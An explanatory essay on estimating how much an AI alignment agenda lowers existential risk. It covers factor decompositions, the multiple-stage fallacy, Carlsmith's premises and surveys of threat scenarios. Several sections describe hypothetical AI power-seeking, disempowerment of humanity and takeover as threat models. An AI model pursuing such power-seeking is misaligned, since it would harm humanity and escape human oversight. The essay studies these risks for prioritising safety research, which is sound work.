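# Estimating how much an AI alignment research agenda reduces catastrophic risk

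## What is being estimated

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend, even when the systems become more capable than the people overseeing them. Their work consists of many research agendas, each with a stated aim and a method for reaching it. Interpretability researchers, for example, study the inner workings of a trained model to find out what it is computing and why. There is not enough money or talent for every agenda, so funders and researchers have to choose among them.

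Suppose a funder can pay for one of two teams. One does interpretability, and the other works on how to align a future AI whose learning algorithms copy those of the human brain. The brain-inspired agenda helps mainly if the brain runs on algorithms that people can understand, and engineers rebuild them before anyone reaches equally capable AI by another route. Interpretability applies to a wider range of systems, but its most ambitious uses need nearly perfect tools. Both agendas could plausibly help, so the choice depends on how much each team's work would lower the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Nobody knows in advance how research will turn out, so the funder has to compare expected risk reductions. The expected risk reduction of a piece of work is the fall in the probability of catastrophe due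 to that work, averaged over the ways the work might turn out.

### Probabilities that nobody can count

The probabilities here are subjective, meaning each is a number expressing how strongly a person believes something, given what she knows. Someone who puts 10% on catastrophe should be about as surprised if it happens as if she had drawn the only red ball from a bag of ten at random. These probabilities can't be measured as frequencies, because nobody can rerun the arrival of advanced AI many times and count the catastrophes.

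Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* (2014) defends putting numbers on one-off questions like this. It asks how donors should compare research projects with more direct help when nobody knows how hard the research problems are, even to within a factor of ten. An analyst can produce a decent estimate of the cost of giving every child a laptop, but not of building an economical fusion reactor. Funders choose among problems of uncertain difficulty anyway, Cotton-Barratt argued, so they already make implicit judgements about which work is worthwhile, and those judgements may be mistaken. Whether writing the judgements down as numbers improves the choice is disputed.

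Estimates of research value contain many conditional probabilities, which are probabilities of one thing given another. For example, a comment by Mo Putera on Hazem's *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (2026) relays the default settings for a small AI misalignment project in a calculator by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The project has a 96.4% chance of making no difference and, if it does make one, a 70% chance that the difference is good. Its overall chance of helping is therefore 70% of the remaining 3.6%, or about 2.5%. Mistaking the 70% for this overall chance overstates it by a factor of nearly thirty.

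An expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a ticket with a one-in-ten chance of paying £50 has an expected value of £5. Suppose a research agenda has a 10% chance of cutting the probability of catastrophe by five percentage points, a 1% chance of raising it by five, and an 89% chance of changing nothing. Its expected risk reduction is 0.5 minus 0.05, or 0.45 percentage points. This is an average across the three outcomes, none of which is a reduction of 0.45 points.

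Some people in the field think the chance that an agenda raises the risk is the main consideration. Michael Dickens, replying to Hazem, holds that much past safety research did harm because it made AI easier to commercialise and so sped up development. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, goes further in the same discussion and says that the whole difficulty is making one's impact positive rather than negative.

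The last concept is the threat model, a description of a path by which advanced AI leads to catastrophe. In the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), David Krueger, who heads the nonprofit Evitable, describes the beginning of one, in which people delegate more and more decisions to AI, including whom to kill in a war, and hand over power as they do so. This path ends in catastrophe if the systems turn out to have the wrong goals and nobody can take the power back. In a different threat model, a small group uses perfectly obedient AI to seize power permanently. Research that makes AI obedient would not block that path and could conceivably make it easier. So nobody can estimate how much an agenda helps without specifying which threat it is supposed to address.

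### Points, fractions and microdooms

A fall in risk from 20% to 10% is an absolute reduction of ten percentage points and a relative reduction of one half. A fall from 70% to 60% is the same absolute reduction, but a relative reduction of only one seventh. Writers on the subject use both measures, and "a 10% reduction" can mean either.

The difference between relative and absolute reduction matters most when people disagree about how much risk there is to begin with. In a forecasting tournament cited by Hazem, with results published in 2023, superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting real events) put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while specialists put it at 3%. If both groups agreed that an agenda would remove a tenth of the danger, they would agree on the relative reduction. But the superforecasters would estimate an absolute reduction of 0.038 percentage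 points and the specialists 0.3, about eight times as much. Expected risk reduction is an absolute quantity, so the disagreement about initial risk carries over to it in full.

The absolute reduction in risk from a single team or person is tiny, so some writers measure it in microdooms. One microdoom is a one-in-a-million absolute change in the probability of existential catastrophe. A percentage point is 10,000 microdooms, so the imaginary agenda with an expected reduction of 0.45 points averts 4,500. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, averting one microdoom saves about 8,000 of them in expectation.

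People argued from very small reductions in risk before the word "microdoom" existed. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk part 1* discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that lowering existential risk by "one millionth of one percentage point" is worth at least a hundred million lives. Bostrom assumes that a catastrophe would mean losing the equivalent of at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives, nearly all of them in the future. A millionth of a percentage point is 10<sup>−8</sup>, or a hundredth of a microdoom, and multiplying it by the lives lost gives at least 10<sup>8</sup>.

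Counting in microdooms leaves out the 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, so people who disagree wildly about how many lives the future could hold can still compare agendas by how much each changes the probability of catastrophe. But their estimates still depend on how long they expect the danger to last. Someone who expects it to last for many centuries will think that a catastrophe averted in this century may well happen later anyway, and will count fewer microdooms for the same work than someone who expects the danger to pass quickly.

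### One agenda, the whole field, one career

The value of an agenda, the value of all safety research, and the value of one person's career are easily confused. Suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety and together lower the risk by ten percentage points, or 100,000 microdooms. The average is 100 microdooms per person, but one more researcher would not necessarily avert another 100.

In *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* (2022), Jordan Taylor gave the alignment community a 10% chance of averting disaster in the scenarios where its work could matter, then divided that chance by the expected number of people in the field. A commenter objected that a field of 500 people should have well over half the chance of a field of 1,000. If so, the marginal value of research (the effect of one more researcher or dollar) is lower than its average value. The commenter suggested crediting the field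 with a fixed percentage reduction in risk for each doubling of its cumulative effort. Going from 1,000 units of effort to 2,000 then reduces risk by roughly as much as going from 500 to 1,000 did, so each unit in the later step is worth about half as much. Hazem adopted this scheme with a default of 5% per doubling, and said that nobody has measured the figure.

Career estimates like these are of limited use to the funder with two teams. Hazem's model adjusts for a researcher's seniority and for the chance that someone equally good would have filled the post. It has no term for what she works on, so it gives the interpretability researcher and the brain-algorithms researcher the same estimate.

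An estimate can also measure either the total or the marginal value of an agenda. The total value is what the world would lose if nobody pursued it. Funders usually make marginal decisions, such as whether to give an existing team two more people, and those hires may add little even if the agenda as a whole is valuable. The Global Priorities Project, a group that worked on comparing ways of doing good, proposed modelling AI safety in marginal terms. It argued that direct work on safety is more valuable if human-level AI is near, while theoretical work and capability building are more valuable if it is far off. An agenda's marginal value can therefore depend on when human-level AI arrives, even if the agenda itself stays the same.

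### The factors

Few people have a usable intuition about whether an interpretability team averts 5 microdooms or 5,000. Decomposition is the attempt to get round this by writing the expected risk reduction as a product or sum of factors that people can estimate one by one. The factors are these:

- R, the total risk, is the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI over the period in question.
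- s, the removable share, is the fraction by which total risk would fall if the threat that the agenda addresses vanished and the other threats stayed as they are.
- p, the success probability, is the chance that the research reaches its stated aim before the AI systems that it targets arrive.
- a, the adoption probability, is the chance, given success, that the developers who matter use the result when it matters.
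- f, the removal fraction, is the part of the addressed threat that the method removes once developers use it.
- c, the counterfactual share, is the part of the benefit that would not have arrived in time without this work.

Doubts about the brain-inspired agenda mostly concern s, because the threat it addresses is a small part of the total if engineers reach advanced AI by another route. Doubts about interpretability are more about f, because a tool that reveals some of what a model is computing may catch only some of the dangerous cases. The list has no separate term for research that does harm, so an estimator who takes Dickens's worry seriously has to let f be negative in some outcomes or add a term. Otherwise the estimate cannot be negative.

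The methods and data for this estimate were developed over about a decade. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) turned a rough model of how hard a problem might be into a formula for benefit per dollar. In a trial on nuclear fusion, the formula gave $22 of benefit to society for each dollar spent. Cotton-Barratt also noticed that he had unintentionally reproduced the criteria of scale, neglectedness and tractability, which the charity evaluator GiveWell and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours were already using informally to choose causes. His *Project overview* (2015) drew this work together. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (David Manheim, 2021) introduced a project to map the hypotheses behind the debate on AI catastrophe and build the map into software that could hold probabilities. The project's summary report, *Modeling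 Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes a first version, which built on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The part of the model dealing with safety agendas was less developed than the rest, partly because it was still unclear how success in many agendas was meant to reduce risk. The microdoom estimates of 2023 gave figures for single careers without using such a map. Since then, new material has come largely from expert surveys, including the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 panel, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews, and two surveys published in 2026 that bear directly on R.

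### How far estimates of total risk differ

In February 2026, 59 people from the existential-risk and AI safety communities gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Machine-learning researchers at large give lower estimates. In its latest survey, the research group AI Impacts polled 1,580 researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median was 10% and the mean 18.3% for extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, according to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) puts the median a year earlier at 5% and the mean at 16.2%. The audience at that event, held at Harvard, averaged 50.5% before it began. Individual estimates listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum*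 (2025) range from under 0.01% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to 99.9% for another computer scientist, Roman Yampolskiy.

Much of this spread comes from who answers. People who attend a meeting on existential risk have mostly decided already that the risk is serious. The AI Impacts sample is skewed differently. Only about 10% of the invited researchers replied, and Portfolio notes that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts found its names. The wording varies too. The Harvard organisers added "unimpeded" to the question they borrowed, which points to an ambiguity in R. A person who answers 10% may mean the risk that remains after all the safety work she expects, or the risk if nobody did any. An agenda's value looks smaller against the first baseline, because that estimate already includes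 some of the agenda's success.

An agenda that removed one per cent of total risk would avert 1,000 microdooms at R = 10%, 2,500 at the February median and 3,400 at the February mean. An error in R changes the result in the same proportion. Hazem used a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe as his default, which he attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety, until one of its members pointed out that the group's published estimate was 25%. If nothing else in the model changes, that correction multiplies the value of a career by roughly 33.

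The same R multiplies the estimates for both alignment teams the funder is comparing, so it does not affect which team ranks higher, as long as her view of R does not also change her view of s. R can affect the ranking if she is comparing either team with pandemic preparedness or malaria nets.

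## Multiplying the factors, and when that is legitimate

Estimators usually combine the six factors by multiplying them:

expected risk reduction = R × s × p × a × f × c

To see where this comes from, consider what has to be true for an agenda to prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened:

1. A catastrophe would happen if nobody supplied the agenda's method (R).
2. That catastrophe would not happen if the threat the agenda addresses vanished (s).
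3. The research reaches its aim in time (p).
4. The developers who matter use the result (a).
5. The method stops the threat once they use it (f).
6. Nobody else would have supplied the method in time (c).

If all six are true, the work averts a catastrophe. The reduction in risk is therefore the probability that all six are true, leaving aside work that does harm.

By the chain rule of probability, the chance that X and Y are both true is the chance of X times the chance of Y given X:

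P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

The same step works for longer lists. The chance that all six conditions hold is the chance of condition 1, times the chance of condition 2 given 1, times the chance of condition 3 given 1 and 2, and so on. The formula uses a letter for each term in this product, so it is exact as long as each letter stands for a conditional probability.

In the formula, p is the chance that the research succeeds in a world heading for catastrophe from the threat it addresses. Those are probably worlds where alignment turned out to be hard or AI arrived quickly. A researcher asked only whether her project will work is thinking about all worlds, including those where alignment is easier or AI arrives more slowly, so her answer is likely to be too high to use as p.

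### Two invented agendas

Suppose a funder is comparing agenda A with agenda B. All the numbers here are invented.

| Factor | Agenda A | Agenda B |
|---|---|---|
| R, total risk | 20% | 20% |
| s, removable share | 50% | 10% |
| p, success probability | 10% | 50% |
| a, adoption probability | 50% | 80% |
| f, removal fraction | 60% | 60% |
| c, counterfactual share | 20% | 20% |
| Expected risk reduction | 600 microdooms | 960 microdooms |

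Agenda A addresses half of the total risk, or ten percentage points. There is a 10% × 50% = 5% chance that the research succeeds and developers use it. If both happen, it removes 60% of that risk, and a fifth of the benefit would not have arrived in time without the work. The product is 0.06 percentage points, or 600 microdooms.

Agenda B addresses only two percentage points of risk, but its method has a 40% chance of being used, eight times A's. Its estimate is higher than A's, at 960 microdooms. The two agendas have the same R, f and c, so the ranking depends only on s × p × a, which is 2.5% for A and 4% for B.

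### One cause behind several factors

Estimating each factor separately, as if the others had no bearing on it, can easily give a wrong answer even when the formula is correct. Suppose that alignment is either hard or easy, with equal probability. If it is hard, the threat that A addresses has an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe, and A's research has a 2% chance of success. If it is easy, the threat has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the research has an 18% chance of success. Both probabilities still average 10%, as in the table, but A is now more likely to succeed when the threat is less likely to cause a catastrophe. The chance that a catastrophe would otherwise occur and the research succeeds is 18% × 2% = 0.36% in either case, whereas multiplying the averages gives 1%. Agenda A is therefore worth 216 microdooms, and p in the formula should be 3.6% rather than 10%.

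A shared cause can also make the estimate too low. With more time before advanced AI arrives, researchers are more likely to succeed and developers are more likely to adopt what they find. Suppose AI is equally likely to come slowly or fast, and A has an 18% chance of success and an 80% chance of adoption if it comes slowly, but 2% and 20% if it comes fast. The averages are again 10% and 50%, but the chance of both success and adoption is 7.4% rather than 5%, which raises A's value from 600 to 888 microdooms. The correct value of a, the chance of adoption given success, is 74% here.

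Ignoring the connections between factors can overstate or understate how much an agenda reduces risk, depending on the case. Before choosing each number, the estimator has to consider what the world would be like if the earlier conditions held.

### Other routes, and matters of degree

The six conditions describe a single route to impact. Research that misses its aim can still produce something useful, and the formula gives no credit for it. Suppose agenda A has a 40% chance of falling short but yielding a weaker tool, which developers adopt half the time and which removes 10% of the threat. With the other factors unchanged, this second route is worth 400 microdooms:

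20% × 50% × 40% × 50% × 10% × 20% = 0.04%

Full success and partial success can't both happen, so the estimator can add the two terms. This raises the estimate for Agenda A to 1,000 microdooms, now above B's.

Agendas can also help each other. If A's tools raised B's chance of success from 50% to 55%, they would add 96 microdooms to B's value, and that increase would count toward A's value. Adding terms is safe only when the cases do not overlap, since otherwise the estimator counts the same averted catastrophe twice. It is also tempting to add too many terms, because someone who likes an agenda can always think of another way it might help.

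Treating a matter of degree as all-or-nothing causes a different error. An adoption probability of 80% could mean an 80% chance that every developer uses the method, or near certainty that four developers out of five do. Both give the same product, but if the fifth developer is careless and their system causes the catastrophe, adoption by the other four removes almost none of the risk. Similarly for f, a monitoring tool that catches 60% of dangerous actions can have a much lower chance of stopping the threat. If an AI system makes ten attempts, any one of which is enough, and the tool has an independent 60% chance of catching each, at least one gets through more than 99% of the time. The remedy is to work out how much risk disappears at each level of adoption or performance, then average the results, weighted by how likely each level is.

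### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks people should never estimate an event's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. His objection, set out in the Alignment Forum reference article *Multiple stage fallacy*, is that people shy away from probabilities that sound overconfident, so splitting almost any event into enough stages can drive its apparent probability towards zero, even if the event goes on to happen.

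His main example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, which implied at most about 2% overall. By late March Trump had passed four of the six. A 50% chance at each of the remaining two would have given him a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

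The low starting figure may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. Silver more likely erred in assuming that a candidate who had already passed four stages, each given even odds, would still face even odds at the fifth. A 75% chance overall requires roughly 80% and 90% for the two remaining stages, which sounds rash to people who have read about overconfidence.

Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's diagnosis in more detail. People multiply unconditional probabilities. Even those who know to use conditional ones don't update far enough, because imagining a surprising event moves a person much less than seeing it happen. People also treat steps as necessary when there are ways round them, and they pick middling probabilities. A motivated sceptic also has a reason to list more stages.

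Giving middling probabilities to each stage of an agenda's success can reverse the ranking of agendas A and B. Suppose the funder splits B's success into three stages: the method works in the laboratory, it works on the most capable models, and it is ready in time. The three conditional probabilities have to average about 79% to match the original 50%. A cautious estimator who writes 65% for each gets 27% overall. Agenda B then falls from 960 to 527 microdooms, below A's 600, although she has learned nothing new about it.

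### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known staged estimate in AI safety is about R. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written while he worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, broke one threat model into six premises. Each probability is conditional on the premises before it, and all of them concern the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans (65%).
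2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage between them (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40%).
6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

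The product of Carlsmith's factors is about 5%, though by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He never claimed much precision. Low and high inputs gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central figure varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

He also anticipated most of Yudkowsky's objection. He warned that people may fail to update on earlier premises, that the number of premises may affect the answer, and that the conclusion can be true even if some premises are false. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He therefore called the product a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two for the missing scenarios.

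An appendix redoes the calculation with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This agreement is weak evidence that the number of premises made no difference, because Carlsmith was trying to keep his probabilities consistent and had become used to thinking in terms of six premises.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that someone trying to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2<sup>n</sup>. Six steps give about 1.5% and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% is close to the geometric mean of these two figures, and Soares feared that the structure of the argument had produced most of that estimate.

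Soares's own numbers are a small test of the effect. On the three-premise version he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% overall. On the six-premise version he gave quick figures that multiplied to 69%. Doubling the number of steps therefore lowered his estimate by eight percentage points, even though he was on guard against the problem. That bias is real but small compared with the gap between his 69% and Carlsmith's 5%. The two men disagreed about the individual steps. Soares expected hardly any cases in which AI causes a trillion dollars of damage and people then bring it under control, because he thought few systems would be capable of that much damage but too weak to take over. Carlsmith replied sympathetically that he had been thinking of revising premise 5 to tie it more closely to premise 4, which amounts to admitting that he may not have conditioned enough.

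They also argued about whether to list the conditions for catastrophe or the conditions for survival. Carlsmith's appendix contains a version in positive terms, which gives a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. Soares answered that in this version humanity is safe if any one of several things goes right, so middling probabilities push the answer towards safety. He thought a fair counterpart would list things that all have to go right, and suggested at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. Someone who gave these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would get a 22.5% chance of survival.

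In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland makes the related complaint that asking how to avoid catastrophe, when the goal should be to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, may bias everyone's estimates downwards.

The survival argument has the same weakness as a bad argument for doom. Its three conditions aren't all necessary, so their product is too low an estimate of survival. As Carlsmith noted, people might survive with less than twenty years' warning, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. His broader reply was that some claims do require many things to happen, and then you should multiply, as with a prediction that you will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Multiplying well depends on identifying the steps that a claim needs. If a hidden cause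 drives several of them, such as a general inability of governments to cope, that cause should become a premise itself.

### Transformative AGI by 2043

A more extreme case appeared two years later. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated the chance of AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, deployed at scale by 2043. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) They entered the essay in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the probability between roughly 10% and 45%. They multiplied ten conditional probabilities:

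| Stage | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
| Chip and power production grow massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
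| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The authors acknowledged that any framework multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They said theirs would be unfair if they had overlooked parallel paths or slipped into unconditional estimates, but denied doing either. They argued that their stages were generic enough to cover many kinds of algorithm, and that their conditioning raised some probabilities and lowered others. In a world close to AGI, they expected chip factories and power plants to be built much faster than otherwise, but also a higher risk of war and strict regulation.

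This is a better defence than most staged estimates have, but it does not address middling probabilities. Ten stages have to average about 79% for the product to reach 10%, and about 92% to reach the most confident judge's 45%. The authors remarked that getting above 10% seems to take unreasonably high probabilities, but Yudkowsky would regard that impression as the source of the error.

Their figures date from 2023, and AI has advanced quickly since then, especially in software, so the first two stages need new estimates before anyone uses the 0.4% today. Treating both as certain raises the result only to 1.7%. But leaving the other eight stages unchanged would repeat Silver's mistake with Trump, because a world where the software arrived early may also attract more investment in chips and power, and have AI systems that help to design them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI would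 speed up hardware much, because energy efficiency was already running into the limits of semiconductor physics, so the main disagreement is over the third stage. If all five technical stages succeeded, the remaining five would give 38%, well inside the judges' range.

The 0.4% is not an upper bound on R either, because the essay sets aside catastrophes in which a superintelligence performs one exceptional feat, such as designing a weapon that kills everyone. It distinguishes these from catastrophes in which AI does a great deal of ordinary work. Running costs hardly matter for a feat that only has to happen once.

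### Conditional estimates and direct checks

Defenders of the method say its faults can be fixed. One of them, Kaufman, was defending his own staged estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work, which Yudkowsky had called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman replied that his probabilities had been conditional all along. For example, he had thought it unlikely that running a simulation of him would be too expensive, because a civilisation that had managed to scan frozen brains would probably have very cheap computers. Nor was he a motivated sceptic, since he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance how probable success had to be for him to sign up.

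He conceded that conditioning on imagined events is hard, and that this is a reason to take such estimates less seriously. He had also made mistakes, such as a first version in which the leftover categories of unspecified failure added up to a 75% chance of failing. But companies routinely predict how many visitors will become customers by estimating the share who get through each step, and he thought this worked much better than guessing the total. That is encouraging for staged estimates in general, though a company can count its customers afterwards and correct its numbers, which nobody can do for existential catastrophes.

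The other fix is to estimate the final probability directly and compare it with the product. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, gave probabilities for the six premises that multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate of catastrophe by 2070 was 65%. Some of the difference may come from scenarios that the six premises don't cover.

A group of superforecasters diverged further. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023), Carlsmith reported their median answers as 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. These multiply to about 0.2%, but their median for all six premises together was 1%. Yudkowsky's objection predicts this gap, but it isn't a clean test, because the product of a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' products even if every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three people judge two stages at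 90% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 50% and 50%. The median for each stage is 50%, so the medians multiply to 25%, but the median of the three people's own products is 9%.

When the product of the factors differs from a direct estimate, something is wrong, but the mismatch doesn't show which number to change. As Carlsmith pointed out, a direct estimate can hide how many separate things have to happen. Someone who vividly pictures a disaster or a research success may not think of the steps leading to it.

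Few people can guess an agenda's value in microdooms directly, so a funder can run the check on an intermediate result instead. The product of the last four factors, p × a × f × c, is the share of its target threat that an agenda would remove, which is 0.6% for A and 4.8% for B. The funder could ask a researcher who knows the field, and has not seen the factors, to guess that share. If the researcher guesses 3% for A, they can review the stages together and look for a probability that is too low, a missing route to impact, or a step the researcher forgot.

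## The share of catastrophic risk an agenda addresses

The removable share, s, is the fraction by which total risk would fall if the threat an agenda addresses vanished and the other threats stayed the same. Suppose there are two independent threats, A and B, each with a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of escaping both is 50% × 50% = 25%, so the total risk is 75%. If either threat vanished, the total risk would fall by 25 percentage points to 50%, so each threat has a removable share of 25/75, or one third.

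The two removable shares sum to only two thirds. Suppose that in 100 worlds, neither threat strikes in 25, only A strikes in 25, only B in 25, and both in 25. Removing A saves the 25 worlds where A strikes alone, which are a third of the 75 catastrophes, and removing B saves another third. The remaining third are worlds where both strike, and no agenda that deals with a single threat can save them.

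People who say that a threat "makes up half the risk" often mean its attributed share, not its removable share. They imagine that a catastrophe has happened and divide the blame among the possible causes, so that the attributed shares sum to 100%. If A and B split the blame equally for the worlds where both strike, each has an attributed share of 50%. If A always strikes before B, it seems more natural to blame A for all 50 worlds where it strikes, and B only for the remaining 25. A's attributed share is then two thirds and B's is one third. Their removable shares are still a third each, because the order in which the threats strike doesn't change how much risk remains when one is removed.

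An estimator can turn an attributed share into a removable one by multiplying it by the probability that no other threat would have caused a catastrophe if this one had been prevented. When A comes first, there is a 50% chance that B would have followed, so A's removable share is two thirds times the remaining 50%, or one third. Suppose the funder considering the brain-inspired agenda thinks that 10% of AI catastrophes would begin with a system whose learning algorithms copy the brain's. If some other kind of AI would have caused a catastrophe later in 60% of those cases, s is 10% times 40%, or 4%.

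Removable shares can also sum to more than 100%. Some catastrophes require two causes, such as a war and AI weapons that make the war unsurvivable. Either preventing the war or keeping AI out of the weapons would remove all of that risk, so each cause has a removable share of 100%. A funder who rescales removable shares to sum to 100% will therefore make them inaccurate.

### When another threat would cause a catastrophe anyway

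Let q<sub>A</sub> and q<sub>B</sub> be the chances that threats A and B would each cause a catastrophe if the other didn't exist. If the two are independent, then

R = 1 − (1 − q<sub>A</sub>)(1 − q<sub>B</sub>)

and removing A lowers the total risk by

R × s = q<sub>A</sub> × (1 − q<sub>B</sub>)

This is the chance that A happens and B doesn't. An agenda that removes a fraction f of A lowers the risk by f times that amount, so the product formula still works. The table shows how the effect of removing a 10% threat changes as the other threat grows.

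| Chance of B | Total risk | Fall in risk if A vanishes | Removable share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10 points | 100% |
| 50% | 55% | 5 points | 9.1% |
| 90% | 91% | 1 point | 1.1% |
| 99% | 99.1% | 0.1 points | 0.1% |

Threat A is equally dangerous in every row, but removing it averts 100,000 microdooms in the top row and only 1,000 in the bottom row, where threat B is almost certain to destroy the world anyway.

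Total risk rises down the table while the value of removing A falls, so R and s have to come from the same set of beliefs. Someone who takes s = 9.1% from a colleague who thinks B has a 50% chance, and multiplies it by her own R of 99.1%, will conclude that removing A is worth about nine percentage points. Her own beliefs imply it is worth a tenth of a point. This is the case where a funder's view of total risk does affect how she ranks two alignment teams.

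When agendas address different threats, their combined reduction in risk is larger than the sum of what each would achieve alone. If two independent threats, A and B, each have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, removing either one lowers the total risk from 75% to 50%, but removing both lowers it to zero. A funder considering work on A therefore has to judge how dangerous B will be after everyone else has finished working on it. If she expects them to cut B from 50% to 25%, removing A lowers the total risk by 37.5 percentage points instead of 25.

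All of this assumes that the threats are independent, and they may not be. Reckless developers, for instance, would make several threats more likely at once. Two threats of 50% each can give very different results depending on how they are connected:

| How A and B are connected | Total risk | Risk if A vanishes | Removable share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never strike in the same world | 100% | 50% | one half |
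| They are independent | 75% | 50% | one third |
| They always strike in the same world | 50% | 50% | zero |

How much an agenda could achieve by removing a threat depends on both how likely the threat is and what else tends to go wrong in the same scenarios.

### What researchers have said about the threats

Surveys have mostly produced attributed shares. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, wrote to 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations, of whom 75 replied. They asked each researcher to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely it was that each of these had been the cause:

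- A single AI system hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world (the "Superintelligence" scenario).
- Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and these fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure in place of the ones people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence over the future.
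- Developments in AI make a war between humans much worse.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

The median answers for the five named scenarios were between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for an additional "other scenarios" option was 20%. The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other".

The medians don't work as shares because they add up to 82.5% at most. A funder who copied them into her formula would leave out more than a sixth of the risk. The same problem affects the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control. Their medians sum to 37.5% or less, but the median respondent gave the three a combined probability of 50%.

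They are also attributed shares, which means the definitions determine which scenario each catastrophe counts towards. A world where AI pursues easy-to-measure goals and a superintelligence also takes over counts only towards the "Superintelligence" scenario. If someone had stopped the superintelligence, people in some of those worlds would still have lost influence to systems with the wrong goals. The removable share of the "Superintelligence" scenario is therefore lower than its attributed share. The difference depends on how often this would happen, which nobody asked the respondents.

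The distinction may also explain why 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues suggested that these people may have found the scenario just as plausible as before but come to expect that something else would happen first, which would lower the share of risk they attributed to it.

The respondents disagreed a great deal. The middle half of the answers for the "Superintelligence" scenario ran from 5% to 20%, and for every scenario at least one person gave 70% or more. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (the kind of confidence people have about a fair die). In a comment on the survey's Effective Altruism Forum page, one of the organisers said that the answers for different scenarios were only weakly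 correlated, although respondents had skipped any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

A commenter also pointed out that the definition of an AI catastrophe covered a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI would have prevented if anyone had built one. The organisers had meant to include such cases but hadn't made this clear, and one respondent remembered being unsure how to treat them. Alignment research that slowed AI down would make this kind of catastrophe more likely but might make the others less likely, so a single share for "war" combines cases that call for opposite remedies. The organisers asked readers to treat the results as rough indications, partly because the scenarios overlapped.

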